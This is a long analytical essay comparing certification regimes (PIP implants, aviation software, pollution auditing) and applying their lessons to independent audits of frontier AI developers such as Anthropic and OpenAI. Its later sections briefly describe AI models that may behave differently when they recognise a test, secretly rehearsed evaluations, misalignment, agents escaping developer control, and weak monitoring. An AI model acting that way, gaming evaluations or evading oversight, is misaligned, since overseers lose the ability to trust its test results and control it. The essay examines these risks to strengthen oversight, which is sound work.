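Tests showed that the gel was an irritant and varied from batch to batch, though AFSSAPS found no evidence that it caused cancer. According to ANSM (2013), the agency that replaced AFSSAPS, PIP implants that ruptured did so after 6.3 years on average. Breast implants usually last more than ten years. About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed.

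### What the courts expected of the auditor

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud from delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required. In 2017 the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or to examine devices or business records, but that it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law.

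After this ruling, the dispute was about what counted as evidence. A French appeal court had cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. A new appeal judgment went against TÜV in February 2021. *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021) reports that the court admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional award of €3,000 for each.

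The strongest evidence against TÜV was in PIP's purchasing records. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year. It had hidden its purchases of the other gel but had not faked any purchases of Nusil. TÜV's auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing department. The appeal court concluded that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and in May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties.

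TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounded because an auditor would have had to separate orders for one gel from orders for many other materials, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. That might explain missing a small shortfall, but it doesn't explain well how TÜV missed a year without any purchases. TÜV also pointed out that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud, but it could have been a victim and still have overlooked evidence of the fraud.

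The Cour de cassation sent questions about compensation to another appeal court, in Lyon. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) cite two further rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

AFSSAPS doubted that an unannounced inspection would have exposed such an elaborate fraud. The French courts thought a surprise visit would necessarily have exposed it, because staff hid the gel only after learning of an audit. The courts overstated this, since one of the inspectors testified that he might have missed the fraud without the photographs. Testing the gel would have been more reliable than an inspection. If two thirds of the implants contained the wrong gel, a laboratory that tested three at random would have had a 4% chance of missing the fraud.

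### The reforms after PIP

The European Commission first responded with non-binding advice in its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013). The European Union then adopted binding rules in the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). The table gives the Regulation's requirements as originally adopted.

| Check | 1993 directive | 2013 recommendation | 2017 regulation |
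|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Optional | At least every third year | At least every five years, at random |
| Tests of products | Optional, where necessary | Samples from at least three types of device, if the body assesses products | A sample at each unannounced visit, or from the market |
| Comparing materials with output | No specific duty | Where swapping raw materials could cause risks | For the highest risk class, where appropriate |

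The Regulation also requires a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if a sample differs from the approved design. These rules closely address the methods PIP used. A company can prepare documents for an auditor much more easily than it can prepare every implant already in a warehouse or hospital.

Manufacturers have complained about the cost and frequency of audits, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rules. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) reports that the proposal would allow only "for-cause" unannounced audits and make regular audits less frequent. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).

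Visiting companies only when regulators have reason to suspect them would save money, but PIP gave regulators little obvious reason for suspicion before 2009. The missing gel purchases would have justified a visit, but only after somebody had compared PIP's purchases with the number of implants. That comparison becomes more important if the EU gives up routine surprise visits.

### Why nobody can test aircraft software enough

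Regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A thousand computers running day and night would take about 342 years to complete those hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined possible ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours should very rarely fail together if their failures are independent. But proving that the failures are independent enough would take about as much testing as proving the original rate.

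An experiment published in 1986 had already given reason to doubt that different versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

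Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using probabilities for what a tester should believe. Let λ be the unknown failure rate, and suppose the tester starts out treating all values of λ as equally plausible. Then:

- The chance of t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀).
- After seeing t₀ such hours, the tester's belief about λ has density t₀e^(−λt₀).
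- Averaging e^(−λt) over that belief gives a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) that the software will run for another t hours without failing.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a one in a million chance of another billion. A tester who wants to be confident about a billion hours must therefore have had strong reasons for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible reasons, including good development methods and experience with similar products, but did not think any could justify a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

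### What DO-178C requires instead

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Engineers first assess what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. They then assign the software a level based on the worst effect it could contribute to, and the level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect | Rate allowed for such a failure, per flight hour | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
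|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No set amount |

Software with no effect on safety is level E and has no objectives. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the person who did the work must check 30 of them.

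Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or someone may have added a function that nobody requested.

As a simplified example of the level A rule, a program might reverse the engines' thrust only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. Those three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome:

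| Lever pulled | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Thrust reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

Following DO-178C gives engineers confidence in the software but not a failure rate, and the standard warns them not to treat a software level as one. The billion-hour target applies to the failure of an aircraft function rather than to its software alone. In *Explicate '78* (2015), Michael Holloway of NASA tried to write out the standard's unstated argument for why meeting its objectives should make software good enough.

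Aviation's record is the best support for that argument. Engineers often point out that investigators have not traced any fatal airliner crash to certified software that failed to do what its requirements said. Certified software still contains mistakes. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to restart the power on Boeing 787s periodically, because all the generators could shut down together after 248 days of continuous power. A counter that goes up every hundredth of a second reaches 2³¹, a common limit for stored numbers, in that time.

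In a more serious incident in October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring at least 110 passengers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one unit had sent data with false spikes, and that the flight control software could not handle a particular pattern of spikes, which its designers had not foreseen. The bureau knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and closely related A340s.

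Even 28 million hours without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below one in nine million hours, an upper limit far above the target. The record also doesn't show how much DO-178C contributed. Airliners also benefit from backup systems, trained pilots and public accident investigations, and designers change most functions slowly. The record is evidence for the whole arrangement, including the standard, but we can't infer from it how safe an unfamiliar product would be if its developer copied only the standard.

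### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

The main failure was in the hazard assessment. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and limited each movement of the tail to about 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted.

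Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had simulated the tail movement to see how pilots reacted, but not the sensor failure that might cause it. In the accidents, pilots also faced a shaking control column and several other warnings.

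Boeing had earlier evidence that the assumption was wrong. According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. If Boeing had adopted that classification, relying on a single sensor would have been very hard to defend, because safety engineers don't accept a design in which one fault can cause a catastrophe.

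The official reviews did not find that a mismatch between the MCAS code and its specification caused the crashes. A perfect check of the code against the specification would have confirmed that MCAS did what Boeing had specified. But the aircraft had another software fault that such a check should catch. Boeing had specified a standard warning for when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the first crash because a warning might have helped maintenance staff find the faulty sensor.

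The 737 MAX is mostly a case of correct software built to a dangerous specification, but it also involved weak outside scrutiny. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the technical review found that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS. When the aircraft returned to service in the United States after a 20-month grounding, MCAS compared both sensors and could activate only once per event.

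### Who pays the auditor

PIP chose and paid TÜV, as manufacturers usually do, but we can't tell from this case whether that affected the audits. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about the effect of this arrangement. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

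Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
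- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were inventing acceptable numbers.

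Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill was not the main problem. Pollution from the plants also fell moderately, by about 0.21 standard deviations and mostly among the worst polluters, which shows that honest reports changed what the factories did.

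The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. The regulator's power to act was also essential, because an honest report gives a plant little reason to cut its pollution if nobody can punish it.

More inspections alone may achieve much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, describes another experiment in Gujarat, which more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants but raised compliance only slightly. The researchers' explanation was that the regulator already directed its inspections at plants it suspected of extreme pollution, and the extra visits mostly went to plants it would not have penalized severely. This gives some support to the EU's proposal for "for-cause" audits, provided regulators have good information about whom to suspect, which they lacked in the PIP case.

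### Certificates for environmental management

ISO 14001 does for environmental management roughly what ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. ISO 14001 sets no limit on how much a company may pollute, but researchers can compare its certificates with measured pollution. Nobody can yet make a similar comparison well for AI certificates.

Some studies found an improvement. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate spent less time in violation of the law, even after statistical adjustment for which facilities choose to get certified. Such adjustments are less convincing than random assignment, because a manager who cares about pollution may both seek a certificate and reduce emissions.

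Philippe Barla (2007) found weaker results when he followed pulp and paper mills in Quebec before and after certification. One measure of water pollution improved, but certified mills did not significantly reduce the solid particles or the amount of wastewater they discharged.

Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) gives one reason why results might differ. Boiral interviewed people at nine certified industrial sites in Canada and found that much of the system could be ceremonial, with staff preparing documents for the audit while daily work went on much as before. Nine sites are too few to show how common this is, but Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found a similar gap between certification and practice in a statistical comparison, *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011). Certified facilities that put the standard into daily practice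 had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly, which did no better than uncertified facilities.

If half of certified plants cut pollution by 10% and the other half change nothing, the average improvement is 5%, but a buyer who sees only a plant's certificate can't tell whether that plant improved at all.

### Which conditions would hold for AI

These cases suggest five conditions under which process evidence is more useful. The conditions come from comparing very different industries, and only the Gujarat experiment comes close to showing cause and effect.

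| Condition | Where it helped or was missing | How far it carries over to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody independent measures the product | Repeat measurements in Gujarat; no tests of PIP's gel by TÜV | Well for repeating a test, poorly for measuring danger itself |
| The party under audit does not choose or pay the auditor | The new system in Gujarat | Well, if there are enough qualified testers |
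| Auditors compare records that are hard to falsify together | PIP's gel purchases and implant numbers | Partly, because a small secret test leaves little trace |
| Engineers know the hazards and write them into the requirements | Most aircraft software; not MCAS | Poorly for general-purpose models |
| Investigators study failures, and designs change slowly | Airliners | Poorly at present, though faster reporting could help |

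Independent retesting should be easier for AI than for implants, because a tester with an ordinary account doesn't have to travel to a factory. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a gel has the same composition whoever tests it. The Gujarat engineers could compare an auditor's figure with the pollution actually coming out of a chimney, while a second AI tester can only repeat the count of harmful answers, perhaps with the same weak grader.

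Changing who pays evaluators looks like the easiest reform to transfer to AI. A regulator could collect a fee from developers, assign evaluators at random, and have a second team repeat part of each evaluation. But random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators, and few organisations can test whether a leading model can help with biological weapons. Developers would also have to give any assigned evaluator enough access to do the work.

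Comparing quantities is also useful for checking AI evaluations. A count of log entries could have exposed Anthropic's missing filters, much as a count of gel orders could have exposed PIP. The method works less well for hidden rehearsals of a test, because a rehearsal takes only minutes on one chip and is harder to spot than the tonnes of silicone PIP needed.

The methods of DO-178C carry over mainly to the ordinary software around a model, such as filters, permissions and logging. An engineer can trace a written requirement to the lines of code that stop thrust from reversing in the air, but nobody can yet trace one to the weights that make a model refuse to help with weapons. Testing every line of code would not help either, since a single request can run nearly all of a language model's code and reveal almost nothing about how the model will answer the next one.

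AI has an advantage over aviation in that experience builds up quickly. A popular model may answer more requests in a day than the A330 and A340 fleets flew hours in many years, so developers could measure fairly rare failures soon after release if they looked for them and reported what they found. This would work for failures such as bad medical advice or help with petty fraud. It would not be an acceptable way to learn about a failure that could kill thousands of people the first time it happens. For those failures, AI developers lack both aviation's long record and its well-understood designs.

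## What audits of leading AI developers conclude

Independent evaluators now publish conclusions about several leading AI developers. Some are about a company's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it described. Others are about the company's argument that its models are safe enough, which takes a different kind of work to assess.

Accountants use standard wording to show how sure they are of a conclusion. ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's general standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance, a firm does enough work to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely, then states an opinion, such as that a developer's test report is accurate in all material respects. To give limited assurance, it does less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest the report is materially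 wrong.

If 5% of a developer's test records are false, a firm that examines ten records at random has a 60% chance of seeing no false ones. A firm that examines 60 has about a 5% chance. Both firms could truthfully report that they found no false records, and a hurried reader might trust both reports equally.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 colleagues, proposes a four-step scale made for AI companies, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and assess more of the company. The last column of the table gives an invented finding about the 3,000 harmful requests.

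| Level | How the audit works | Status in January 2026 | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline | "The records we received show 3,000 requests and no harmful answers" |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers | "We repeated the test with the same result, and the company followed its rule for releasing models" |
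| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible | "We found no unreported runs on the company's computers" |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible | "The company did not rehearse the test in secret" |

The AAL-2 finding is useful because it makes invented results unlikely and means the company did not break its own rule by releasing the model. But the finding concerns only process, so the test or the rule could still be flawed. If the grader counts apologies as refusals, the auditors will reproduce that mistake when they repeat the test. The company may also have followed a lax rule, such as one that allows release after any test with fewer than 50 harmful answers.

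The findings in the last two rows also concern process. They would give a reader more confidence in the company's honesty, but an honest developer can still trust a poor test. Most of the faults Anthropic disclosed in 2026 were honest mistakes of this kind.

The paper recommends that auditors judge a company's practices against regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies, and that they choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company picked. An auditor who chose the measures could reject the 3,000 requests as too easy. Two audits at the same level can therefore support conclusions of very different value, so readers should look at the conclusion before the level.

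Another recommendation is that every finding state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when they no longer hold. A finding about refusals would expire the day the developer replaced a filter, whereas a management-system certificate usually remains valid for three years regardless of changes to the model.

### Judging a company by one of its parts

Even a careful auditor can examine one thing and draw a conclusion about another. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial or simplified unit, such as one component tested by itself, as enough to judge the risk from a whole system or company. Risk, on this view, comes from the way a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact. An auditor could make the error in several ways:

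| What the auditor examines | What the auditor wrongly concludes | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The product refuses harmful requests | Tools and instructions that change its behaviour |
| The public product | The company's filters work | Other routes to the same model |
| Released models | The company's models pose little risk | Stronger models that only staff use |
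| The written release policy | Dangerous models stay unreleased | An executive who can waive the policy |

An auditor who tested only Anthropic's public product in late 2025 could have made the second mistake, because the filters against bioweapons were off on the platforms the company's contractors used.

The third mistake is harder for outsiders to avoid, since they may not know that a stronger model exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that dealt with it directly. METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, particularly the risk that they might end up running outside their developer's control. An assessment like this needs the companies' cooperation, and all four took part voluntarily.

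A wider audit also has less time for each subject. An auditor with 100 working days can use them all on one model's weapons tests, or give five days to each of 20 subjects. The wider audit is less likely to miss a whole area of risk, but more likely to accept a weak test in one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* allows individual audits to specialise, provided that all the audits of a company together cover everything. Someone then has to keep track of which areas no audit has covered.

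### Reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments

METR has also reviewed several written arguments in which Anthropic concludes that its models pose little risk. A reviewer of such an argument checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. In its review, METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse and badly framed, and that people in earlier METR research had found it hard to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

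Anyone with the raw survey answers could have caught the miscounted one, and Anthropic could easily correct it. The corrected survey would still be poor evidence, because the main problems were whom Anthropic asked and how it asked them. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field since its release.

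Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR reviewed both versions and recommended that people read its review of the original. METR (2026) had done the same in March with a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Publishing both reviews is good practice because if a company corrects its argument before outsiders see it, they get a better document but cannot learn how often the company's first attempt is wrong.

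The most important of these reviews concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic built its case on eight claims, which fall into four groups:

- **Ability:** The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
- **Alignment:** Expected harm from known misalignment is low. Severe unknown misalignment that appears everywhere is very unlikely, and the kind that appears only in some contexts would do little expected harm.
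- **Safeguards:** Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. It is only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.
- **Completeness:** Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats, and there is little risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low in July, but they based this more on the models' limited abilities than on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one.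 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason for the agreement matters as much as the agreement. If a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of trying if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail, the overall risk is 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.2%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%, or 25 times as high. A company that argues the risk is low because its models are limited has to make that argument again for each stronger model, and will eventually need much better evidence about alignment or safeguards.

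That point may not be far off. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and described it as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. The October review covers July's models, so it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight." They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

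The veto could still mislead readers about reviews in general. If a company received six favourable reviews and four unfavourable ones, and blocked two of the unfavourable ones, the public would see six favourable reviews out of eight, even though every sentence in them might be honest. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked any of METR's reviews, but readers can rule this out only if the reviewer is free to disclose a veto.

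### What Anthropic removed in November

Two documents that METR published on 5 November concern the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, though the warning is less useful if the company doesn't recognise it.

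According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording did.

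An auditor who compared the public sentence with the private estimate would have had to mark the sentence correct, since 1.97 is less than two. But the sentence left out the uncertainty, which a reader needed to know to judge how close the company was to a figure it had chosen to mention.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information than the October review of misalignment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors.

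That concern is reasonable. The best evidence of how Anthropic speeds up its research may be what a competitor would need to copy its methods, and helping competitors move faster could make everyone less safe. But the concern also means that the public is likely to see the least about the area where METR has the most to report.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was removed. They still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence well, and METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it.

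Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and they could tell good evaluators from bad ones.

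METR came close to this in its August investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It published its methods, though not the prompts it gave to the AI models that helped with the analysis. Cotra wrote that if you read the report carefully, "your interpretation of what it means is about ..." Nobody outside METR and Anthropic could claim to understand the November assessment that well.

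A company could share the full evidence without publishing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving unredacted reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator with its own specialists could then check METR's reading of the evidence without revealing anything to competitors. This would help the public only if the regulator could announce that it disagreed with METR.

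### Evaluators inside the companies

The terms on which evaluators work vary a good deal, even between one evaluator and one company.

| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Assessment of faster research, November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive other internal data | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could say so |
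| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The model through its programming interface, and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit it, but METR approved the final version |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with the evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR staff now have much the same access to the company as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

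OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It agreed on a scope of work with each of four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators can notice things that a company would not think to report. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a filter keeps failing. Evaluators can also follow a question from one system to the next without waiting for the company to send documents. Both advantages depend on trust between the evaluators and the staff, which makes it more awkward for the evaluators to write a damning report about the staff.

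Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. The essay came out in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised the arrangement and compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges makes four main objections:

- **Personal ties:** METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.
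- **Numbers:** METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands.
- **Money:** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received ten million dollars through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
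- **Power:** A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

METR confirms part of this, acknowledging that it uses a significant number of free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Its other support comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

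The objection about money is the weakest of the four. Gyges admits being unable to prove that Coefficient Giving meant its grant to reach METR, and money that passes through two other organisations gives Anthropic little control over what METR writes. The free tokens matter more, because an evaluator can't test a model without using it. METR would lose much of its work if the leading companies stopped giving it access, even if none of them ever paid it.

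The objection about power is therefore the strongest. Access is worth more to METR than a fee would be, and Anthropic decides whether to renew it. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors reported far more truthfully when factories neither chose nor paid them and engineers repeated some of their measurements. Anthropic chose METR, and no second team has the access needed to repeat its work.

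METR has publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that its monitoring looked weaker than advertised and that its models might have crossed a warning threshold. This is some evidence in METR's favour, because an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have left those criticisms out. But in all three of these reviews METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. A good evaluator would agree if the risk really was low, but a timid one might agree regardless, so the agreement doesn't help to show which kind METR is. A second evaluator with the same access could help to show this by reaching its own conclusion before reading METR's. OpenAI has four assessors and could arrange such a check if it let their scopes overlap.

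Six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but they can't watch a company of thousands. It therefore matters a great deal which questions they investigate, and evaluators should be able to choose those questions themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safeguards for auditors' independence, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms so that companies can't choose an auditor for its leniency. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors," modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be subject to these rules. These contributors know the work well, but they stand to gain if demand for audits grows.

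### What state laws require

In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, the first American state law that requires audits of frontier AI developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

California and New York rely on disclosure instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first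 violation.

Disclosure laws give outsiders a written promise to compare with what the company does, and an annual audit gives somebody the job of making the comparison. How much an Illinois audit reveals about safety will depend on which question the auditor answers. For the developer that sent its model 3,000 requests, the answers could differ sharply:

| Question for the auditor | What the auditor needs | Possible answer |
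|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its own framework? | The framework, test records and interviews with staff | Yes. It ran the promised test and applied its release rule. |
| Is the framework adequate? | Knowledge of the hazards and of better tests | No. It tries each request once, in plain English. |
| Is the model safe enough? | Strong evidence about the model, and a justified limit on risk | Nobody can tell from this test. |

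The first question suits an annual audit best. Accounting firms already know how to compare conduct with a document, and two competent firms would usually agree on the answer. The audit would also catch real failures, such as a developer that promised to test every model and skipped one. But the developer writes the framework, and the audit can be only as demanding as that framework.

An auditor needs much the same expertise as METR's reviewers to answer the second question, and two good auditors might disagree. A developer could reasonably object to a penalty that depended on which auditor it hired. A law could deal with this by penalising only clear breaches of the framework, while requiring the auditor to publish its opinion, with reasons, on whether the framework is adequate. Customers, journalists and regulators could then judge those reasons.

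Annual audits cannot yet be expected to answer the third question. Specialists tried to answer it in the October review of Anthropic. Their best guess was that the risk was low, for a reason that may not apply to the next model, and they warned that the evidence could not rule out misalignment. An honest answer with these caveats is more useful to a regulator than an unqualified pass, but it would be hard to turn into a certificate.

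## Whether process assurance displaces safety evidence

A company can put a certificate on its website, but a judgement as heavily qualified as METR's is much harder to advertise. Clear statements about procedures might therefore crowd out uncertain evidence about safety. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Checking a process costs less than finding out whether a product is safe.
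2. Laws and markets reward companies for having the certificate.
3. People who see the certificate take it to mean that the product is safe.
4. Companies and their overseers therefore put more effort into whatever the certifier checks, and less into everything else.

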